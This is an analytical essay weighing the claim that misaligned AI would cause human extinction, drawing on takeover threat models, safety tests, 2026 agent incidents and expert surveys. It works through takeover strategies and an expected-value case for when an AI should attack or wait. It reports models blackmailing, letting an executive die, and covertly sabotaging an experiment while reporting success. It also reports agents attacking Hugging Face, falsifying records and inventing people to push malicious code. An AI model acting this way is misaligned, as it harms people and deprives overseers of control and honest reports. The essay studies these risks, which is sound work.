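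A more important limitation is that most of the obstacles RAND describes depend on humans still running the world. People monitor chemical production, notice outbreaks, isolate themselves and keep the power stations working. An AI that had already taken over would face few of these obstacles, and taking over might not require many deaths. Some critics of the study point out that the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. That figure excludes the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting. Once an AI had control, it could spend centuries killing everyone who was left. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that it would be difficult for an AI to kill everyone without taking over first, but much weaker evidence about what could happen after a takeover.

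The same limitation applies to the requirement that the AI want extinction. The RAND team argues that nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally, because they would have to hide what they were doing from human observers. After a takeover, the AI would not need to hide anything. An indifferent AI whose industry made the Earth too hot for people would cause extinction without having it as a goal.

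### Survivors

RAND's hypothesis is a version of the resilience argument, the argument that people are too many, too spread out and too resourceful for any disaster to kill them all. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* notes that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often raised this argument. They pointed out that large populations already live in remote and harsh places, where they could survive a nuclear or biological strike. An AI might not bother to pursue them, since they would be no threat to it unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

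History gives this argument some support. By one estimate, epidemics killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but the survivors have many descendants today. Another estimate, based on how long the human genus has lasted, puts the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity in any given year below 1 in 870,000. But volcanoes and plagues do not search for survivors, so this record is weak evidence about an AI that could.

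An adversary that keeps attacking could kill many more people than a single disaster would. If a disaster kills 99% of eight billion people, 80 million survive. If two more disasters each kill 99% of those who are left, only 8,000 survive, which is close to the smallest population that RAND thinks could recover. Three unrelated disasters probably wouldn't do this, because the survivors of the first would tend to be the most isolated and best prepared, which would also help them survive the next. But an adversary could adapt its methods to whatever had saved them. RAND also recognised that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to later natural disasters.

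An AI could be a lasting danger to survivors without hunting for them. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence in uncontested control to a technological civilisation in its own right, whose industry would keep growing until it reached the limits of the solar system's matter and energy. A remote island is a good place to avoid a plague, because somebody has to bring the disease there, but it would offer no protection if this industry heated the atmosphere or blocked the sunlight.

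I think this reply defeats the resilience argument if the AI has permanent control and no concern for people, but it is much weaker if people could still stop the AI. AISafety.info accepts that people could survive if they stopped a takeover partway through, or if the AI cared about them a little.

### Deaths that nobody intends

The RAND team thinks extinction would have to be deliberate, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one way it might happen unintentionally. The paper uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts cases into five categories by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. It illustrates each category with a story.

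| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. |
| States | Countries give drone fleets automatic orders to retaliate, and small clashes escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a deadly disease. |
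| Individuals | A small group rehearses an attack in simulated worlds and then carries it out. |
| AI | AIs seize power with the help of human allies, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use living things as fuel and materials. |

Any omnicide fits at least one category, and a case that fits several goes into the first that applies. An omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill at least some people, so the war between states counts even though nobody wanted it to kill almost everyone.

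In the stories about states, institutions and individuals, AI mostly does what people tell it to. AI would cause the deaths in these stories, but it wouldn't be misaligned as most people in this debate use the term. Anyone who cites the whole taxonomy to support Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore counting risks outside their argument.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories because people who hear that AI could cause extinction often ask how. They say the outcomes are not inevitable and that people can work to avoid them, and they give no probabilities. If every step in a story is possible and the steps fit together, the story shows that its outcome is possible, but not that it is likely, however convincing the details are. The five categories cover every case, so their probabilities must add up to the total risk, but that total could be 0.01% or 90%.

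Stories like these are more useful for finding the steps an outcome depends on. In the story where nobody intends to kill, people can't protect their food supply because they have become a minority of voters. That outcome depends largely on whether countries would give many robots the vote or let them gain similar power another way. People can debate whether that would happen, and prevent it, without settling how likely extinction is overall.

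### Winning by numbers

An AI would seemingly have to be extraordinarily capable to meet RAND's requirements. Karnofsky argues that AIs no more skilled than people could still defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. He sets motive aside and asks readers to assume that the AIs all work together to overthrow humanity.

In 2022 he made a rough calculation for a human-level AI that arrives around 2036. He assumed that training it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, while running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

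10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or software engineer. The AIs could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on the same ones.

People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would have to behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate. Karnofsky thinks they could use money, promises or threats to recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. They could then build up their numbers and military strength until they could win an open conflict.

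One reader asked whether a company that had spent nearly its whole budget on training could afford to run all these copies. Karnofsky replied that investors would probably put up at least as much again once the AI had proved transformative, and that computing would get cheaper. That seems right, but the calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, there would be three million copies instead of 300 million, which is a large workforce but too small to defeat humanity by numbers alone.

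The argument depends even more on the assumption that the AIs would all cooperate. Karnofsky's total matters less if AIs from different companies oppose each other, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they wouldn't. He expects people to see some warning signs but not necessarily to act in time, because revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. Another reader objected that almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have more reason to unite against it than they usually do in a civil war.

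Even if Karnofsky is right, people could be defeated in his sense and still be alive. Three hundred million AIs that can act only through computers can't repair a power line themselves. They would need robots or cooperative people to do it, and until they had enough robots, they wouldn't meet RAND's requirement that they can run without human maintainers.

### How the answer changes with the AI's strength

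An AI that still depends on human workers would destroy itself by killing everyone. The blog essay *Extinction Attacks* points out that the AI's chips would wear out within a few years, and that replacing them requires mines, factories, shipping and electricity grids in many countries. An attack could also fail. If a disease intended to kill billions killed 100 million and people traced it back to the AI, they would probably try to delete every copy of it. More preparation would make the attack more likely to work, but would also give people more chances to discover it.

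However, a weaker AI may have the most to gain from hurting people, because they can still switch it off. Killing half of humanity might be enough if the AI could then gain power faster than the survivors could recover. If such an AI turned to mass killing, it would therefore be more likely to cause mass casualties than extinction.

A misaligned AI could also wait. It might bargain with people, pursue its aims in secret, or behave well for decades while people gave it more and more authority, and it could still attack later if any of these stopped working. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success now and a 90% chance once the AI has grown stronger. If the AI cares only about success, it should wait unless it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that people will catch, retrain or replace it first, since 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. AI companies replace their models often, so an AI that didn't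 expect its successors to share its aims could have a reason to attack early, even if it would probably fail.

An AI far more capable than people, with its own robots and factories and no serious opposition, could kill everyone. I don't see how people's numbers or resourcefulness could save them. But the AI would also have less need to kill them, since they would no longer threaten it and it could probably guard them with little effort. Their survival would then depend mainly on what the AI wanted and whether it would limit its industry for their sake.

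The most dangerous AI might be one that could manage without people but was still vulnerable to them, as some commenters on Redwood Research's notes feared. If AI passed through that stage in a few days, there would be little time when killing people was both possible and useful to it. If the stage lasted years, people would have longer to notice the danger and defend themselves, but the AI would also have longer to find an opportunity to attack.

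## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

Nobody has built an AI that could sustain itself without people, so evidence from today's systems is indirect. Researchers can still check things that bear on the argument's premises: whether current AIs let people come to harm when a goal seems to require it, whether they resist shutdown or acquire resources when nobody has asked them to, and whether they steadily pursue a wrong goal or make scattered mistakes. Barnett and colleagues complained that pessimists offer too few predictions that can be tested this way.

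### Letting an executive die

In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests in which an AI model worked as an agent inside a fictional company. The model read the company's emails, from which it might learn that the company planned to replace it or had plans that conflicted with its goal. In some scenarios it could respond with blackmail. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts the most extreme scenario, in which an executive was trapped in a room where the oxygen and temperature were falling, and the model could prevent the rescue.

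According to The Decoder, most models disabled an emergency alarm when they faced replacement or a goal conflict, even after a warning about the consequences. GPT-4.5 justified this as protecting "American interests".

This looks like evidence for premise 1, that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to whether people live. But the Anthropic researchers called the scenario "highly improbable", and a model that recognises a story may continue it the way such stories usually go. One of their findings counts against that explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people much more often when it described the situation as real than when it described it as a possible test. One would expect the opposite if it had just been continuing a story, though a model's statements about what it believes aren't always reliable.

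*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later investigation of its own models' failures, attributes them mostly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When placed in a dramatic conflict with access to a company's email, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from the text it was originally trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

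Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways of retraining it. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their dilemmas but faced none of its own, worked equally well.

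If the models had been firmly committed to putting their goals above people's lives, a modest amount of ethical advice probably wouldn't have changed their behaviour. But a low score can also mean that a model has learned what the test looks like. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those scenarios.

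Newer models do well on the original tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing people in testing and get perfect scores. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with several models, and found no harmful action in any of the 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method. In some of the blackmail runs, the model reached its length limit before it finished, but it was refusing at that point. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, since a model may have read about the published ones. It didn't rerun the scenario with the dying executive.

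In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one simulation, an AI research agent had objected to an experiment because it would stop a model from saying that it withdrew its consent, and the project leader had overruled the objection. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that people would restart the job if it were cancelled, so it secretly made the procedure do nothing and reported success. All 11 other models sometimes blocked or changed the work openly, but only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in one of its 20 runs.

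These figures aren't estimates of how often such behavior happens in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for interesting failures and adjusted this scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twelve of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs included a mention that it might be in a test. Twenty runs can also miss infrequent sabotage. A model with a 10% chance of sabotage in each run would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of showing none in 20 runs.

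Gemini apparently acted on a moral concern about another AI, even though its operators had considered that concern and rejected it. This was misalignment, because the developers and users didn't want it, but it wasn't indifference. It fits Christiano's suggestion that an AI might care about others in ways that conflict with what people want. Such an AI could be dangerous if it had more power, but it might still give some weight to human lives.

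### Shutdown, resources and forbidden shortcuts

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests for instrumental convergence more directly, using a benchmark of 76 tasks called InstrumentalEval. Another AI model checks whether the tested model's answers contain reasoning about things like evading shutdown, running extra copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this benchmark to follow one fairly small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. It focused especially on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results (here, answers that a program can check, as in maths and coding). If pursuing a reward makes a system seek power, one might expect to see it at this stage.

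| Stage of training | Tasks with power-seeking answers (of 76) | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 | 38% |
| Early in reinforcement learning, at the peak | 35 | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 12% |

Between the first stage and the last, 13 tasks changed from a power-seeking answer to a harmless one, and three changed the other way. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the overall fall probably isn't due to chance. The height of the peak is much less certain, because a second AI grader agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point.

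The result is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning pushes models steadily towards power-seeking. But a model rewarded for solving short maths problems gets little practice in gathering resources or dealing with opposition. InstrumentalEval also measures what a model writes, which can differ from what it would do with real tools.

Tests of models' actions can also be hard to interpret. Some studies reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that later analysis found unclear instructions explained much of this. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) discusses experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research. It attributes self-preserving behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the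 situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Bostrom would also have predicted self-preservation without a survival instinct.

To make their tests less dramatic, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven ordinary office tasks, such as preserving a training run that a cost-control system was about to end. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. They ran eight versions of each task three times per model, for 1,680 runs. The instructions allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions and clearly forbade it in most of the others.

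The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of these, a rate of around 17%, while the other eight models averaged about 2%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Most models didn't take the shortcut even when it would have helped, which supports Grace and Thorstad's view that an agent can find power useful without usually pursuing it. But blocking the official procedure produced the most violations, which suggests a way things could get worse. An office assistant can nearly always do its job by permitted means, but an AI with a very ambitious goal might often be blocked because people wouldn't permit what it wanted to do.

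### Too much of one thing

Premise 3 is that an AI would want ever more of something. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep going when they plainly should stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were each given four simple tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps per task. The first task was to keep a quantity close to a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady, and the second was to do this with two quantities at once. The third was to divide a limited harvest between two goods, each of which became less valuable the more of it the model had. The fourth was to harvest a resource without exhausting it. After each step, the model could see the new figures and its reward.

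Both models could usually handle one target, but with two they often did well for a while and then kept increasing one quantity while neglecting the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini repeatedly raised its dose by five until it was adding 325 at a time, and overshot the target by almost 11,000. In a trial of the harvest task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to the first good. A hint that the goods needed balancing helped a lot, though it didn't prevent every failure.

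Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may revert to unlimited maximisation when they are confused or, more mundanely, that a model gradually starts copying its own recent actions. The second explanation seems better, because overshooting the target lowered the reward, so a model trying to maximise its reward would have stopped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also drives some quantities to extremes, but it does so because that improves its score.

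A model stuck in a pattern like this could do real damage if it controlled a chemical plant, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone, because it wouldn't change its approach when people resisted. Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the results may not apply to today's agents.

### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like inconsistency. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

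error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and incoherence, as defined here, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model whose answers average 3, with a variance of 1, has an error of 3² + 1 = 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A model whose answers average 1, with a variance of 4, has a lower error of 1² + 4 = 5 but an incoherence of 80%.

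Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

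Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and sometimes less, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, premise 2 is doubtful, because an AI that optimises has to pursue the same goal for a long time.

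However, their measure can be misleading about the failures that matter most here. Suppose an AI tries to escape in a proportion *p* of runs and behaves perfectly in the rest. Score an escape attempt as 1 and good behaviour as 0, which is the right result. The average is *p*, so the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, and the incoherence is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*

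An AI that tries to escape in 5% of runs therefore scores as 95% incoherent, even if it plans every attempt carefully and always has the same reason. An AI that waited for a good opportunity would also score as highly incoherent until opportunities became common.

Incoherence can also rise because bias falls, even if the model is no more erratic. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts made results more coherent. If an AI averages ten independent answers, the variance falls to a tenth and the bias stays the same, so developers who run many copies of an AI together may remove much of the inconsistency. None of this shows that current failures are purposeful, and most failures on long tasks are probably just mistakes.

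More recent agents can also keep to a goal for longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that managed a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with the goal of maximising its profits. Recent models stuck to this goal even under pressure to drop it, but they often drifted after seeing a record of a weaker agent doing so. The researchers point out that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct.

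### Hostile attitudes from narrow training

An AI could also come to want people dead, rather than just being indifferent to them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on insecure code could make it broadly misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this effect as appearing in answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, which have nothing to do with code. The model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so its safety training hadn't simply stopped working.

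Researchers have since produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. It appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models, and even a very small change to a network can cause it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call the effect "broad (yet uneven)", because the same training worsens a model's answers to some questions much more than others. They found that patterns inside the model before the harmful training could help predict which questions these would be.

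These experiments show that developers could accidentally create a hostile-sounding AI by training it on data that seems to have little to do with hostility. They provide less evidence about how such an AI would act, because they test what a model trained to write careless code writes when asked for its views on ruling the world. A model that expresses contempt for people in a chat may not act on it over months of work.

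The findings also count somewhat against the idea that training picks goals almost at random. Training models on bad advice in one area made them behave worse in others, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on thoughtful advice about ethics made it behave better in situations that looked quite different. In both cases the model seems to have picked up something like a general character, of a kind familiar from human writing. That gives developers more influence over the result than the counting arguments imply, though they may not use it well, and the character may not last in a much more capable system.

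### The attack on Hugging Face

*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* discusses an agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training, although no prompt had asked it to. Its developers called this an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning. For years, sceptics could say that AIs misbehaved only in scenarios written to make them misbehave. This incident was an early exception, and those of summer 2026 were much larger.

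In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on a benchmark that required them to break into target software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The fullest outside account of what happened is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of the three investigators was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

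Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some recognised that this was outside their task but took part anyway. At least one refused because it judged the attack malicious.

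The agents apparently had a narrow motive. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

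More troublingly, one agent coordinated hundreds of others and gave them assignments. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group, and many looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The agents seriously breached Hugging Face's production systems, but nobody is known to have been physically hurt. METR's account is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read around 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but one reader argued that investigators of such incidents should have full access and editorial independence.

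### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test did not allow.

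| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect, and it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

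Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, but this isn't a reliable rate for the model. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. An error in some of the prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

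AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought everything was part of the test. Nobody had told them not to deceive anyone. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. So this sort of behaviour doesn't reliably become less common as models improve, even though the blackmail scores fell.

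### A dangerous pattern or narrow aims

Many people took these incidents as a sign that the warnings were right. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. On this reading, the agents did what instrumental convergence predicts, gathering information and allies, deceiving people and trying to avoid detection in order to pass a test. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had been calling this sort of thing "genie behavior", and he applied the term to AISI's agents in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

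The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence on two points that earlier arguments had to assume. It lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI failures on long tasks are mostly random. The agents also cooperated without anyone telling them to, as Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win by numbers requires. But they came from one company and faced very similar problems with the same scorer, so cooperation was much easier than it would be among AIs from rival companies with different goals.

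A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence essay offered a more modest explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their task. They showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake or of having plans for after the test, and much of the activity died down when their runs ended. AISI likewise concluded that its agents were fundamentally trying to solve the challenge. Both sets of agents were doing cybersecurity tests, which involve breaking into systems. They targeted computer systems and the people in charge of them, and did not try to kill anyone.

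The two readings largely agree about what the agents did but differ over what a narrow aim would lead to in a far more capable system. Pessimists can reply that even a modest aim is enough to make such a system dangerous, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued about an AI whose only aim was a hundred paperclips. But breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that the agents would do anything to pass a test, just as cheating on taxes doesn't show that a person would rob someone.

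How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising they were on each view. Take some invented numbers. Suppose you gave the pessimists' theory a 20% chance of being right, and thought it made incidents like these 90% likely by now, while the alternatives made them 60% likely. After seeing them, you should raise your probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

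The increase would be larger for someone who had considered such incidents very unlikely, because they thought developers could easily keep agents within bounds, than for someone who already expected capable but careless agents to cause trouble.

Neither incident required the agents to choose between their task and somebody's life. The 2025 scenario did, but it was fictional, and nobody can ethically run it with a real person at risk. Researchers could get closer by studying what makes agents stop. Some of OpenAI's agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on, while at least one refused. If agents broke rules about computer systems but reliably stopped when they came to believe that people would be hurt, the narrow reading would be much more convincing. If that belief was well founded and made no difference to what they did, that would be the first strong evidence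 from a real system for the indifference that the extinction argument assumes.

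## What experts and forecasters believe

AI researchers and professional forecasters have given many estimates of how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Most of the widely quoted figures can't show how many respondents expect mass death, because the surveys combine extinction and permanent loss of control in a single question.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, it asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% could reflect a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone, or a 10% chance that they take permanent control and leave almost everybody alive.

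*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

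The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across all three versions of the question in the fourth survey, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If a few more people had chosen a lower number, the median would have been below 10%, so the doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a median of 10%, with a quarter of researchers putting the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

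The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. One version in 2023 asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, which is the closest of the questions to misalignment. Grace and colleagues got a median of 10% for it, compared with 5% for AI advances in general, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so the results don't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but a difference between 5% and 10% could easily come from the phrasing.

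*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked researchers to suppose that machines could outperform humans at every task, and to divide their probability among five kinds of long-run impact. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This is much lower than the 16.2% for AI advances in general, even though the question assumes very powerful AI and extinction is only one example of what would count. Perhaps the mean was lower because respondents saw four other outcomes listed beside the worst one.

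Answers about dates also depend on how the question is framed. In the fourth survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects and the selection of participants among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

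Only 10% of the invited researchers responded, so selection could in principle change the result completely. Of those who responded, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. Among all invited researchers, that share could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, and Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

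Attendees at a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the event began. Their median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%. Most of the gap between them and the researchers probably comes from who chose to attend, though the organisers had also changed the question's wording and more than two years had passed since the survey.

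A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that already exist, such as deepfakes. In the fourth survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio.hu cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

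### Forecasts that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths more directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts about near-term events. They made predictions, discussed them in groups and revised them, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

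Forecasters in the tournament gave separate probabilities for an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity and for extinction from AI. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The last row comes from a newer survey by the same institute.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
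| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe (2022 tournament) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI (2022 tournament) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI catastrophe (2026 survey) | 5% | 2.4% |

In the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median probability of catastrophe, and for superforecasters it was less than a fifth. This suggests that both groups thought such a catastrophe would usually leave survivors, which fits the resilience argument many of them made.

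That conclusion is uncertain, because dividing one median by another doesn't show what a typical forecaster believed. Suppose three forecasters put the chances of catastrophe and extinction at 2% and 2%, 12% and 3%, and 40% and 36%. The medians are 12% and 3%, as they were for the experts, but two of the three forecasters think a catastrophe would be at least 90% likely to kill everyone.

The forecasts still look very different from those of Levin, who thought a superintelligence was much more likely to kill practically everyone than to leave many survivors. Part of the difference is that the tournament's question also covered catastrophes caused by people using AI to make a weapon, or by a system far weaker than a superintelligence. Survivors seem most likely in those cases, so the forecasts don't show what the same people would expect if a misaligned superintelligence took over.

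None of these surveys asks that conditional question, so two people who both give extinction a 3% chance could still disagree widely about how likely a takeover is and how many people it would kill.

### Newer forecasts

The last row of the table is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys repeatedly. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. For 2100, the superforecasters' figure is close to that of the tournament's superforecasters. The experts' figure is less than half that of the tournament's experts, but different people took part, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

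The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The forecasts depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

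Even 10% is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. An expert who thought a superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone could keep the total risk at 10% only by giving superintelligence at most about a 10.5% chance of arriving by 2100 (0.10 / 0.95), in a world where AI had already caught up with the best humans by 2030. The median expert more likely rejects the claim, or expects government action or better safety techniques to prevent the disaster. Some panellists wrote that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

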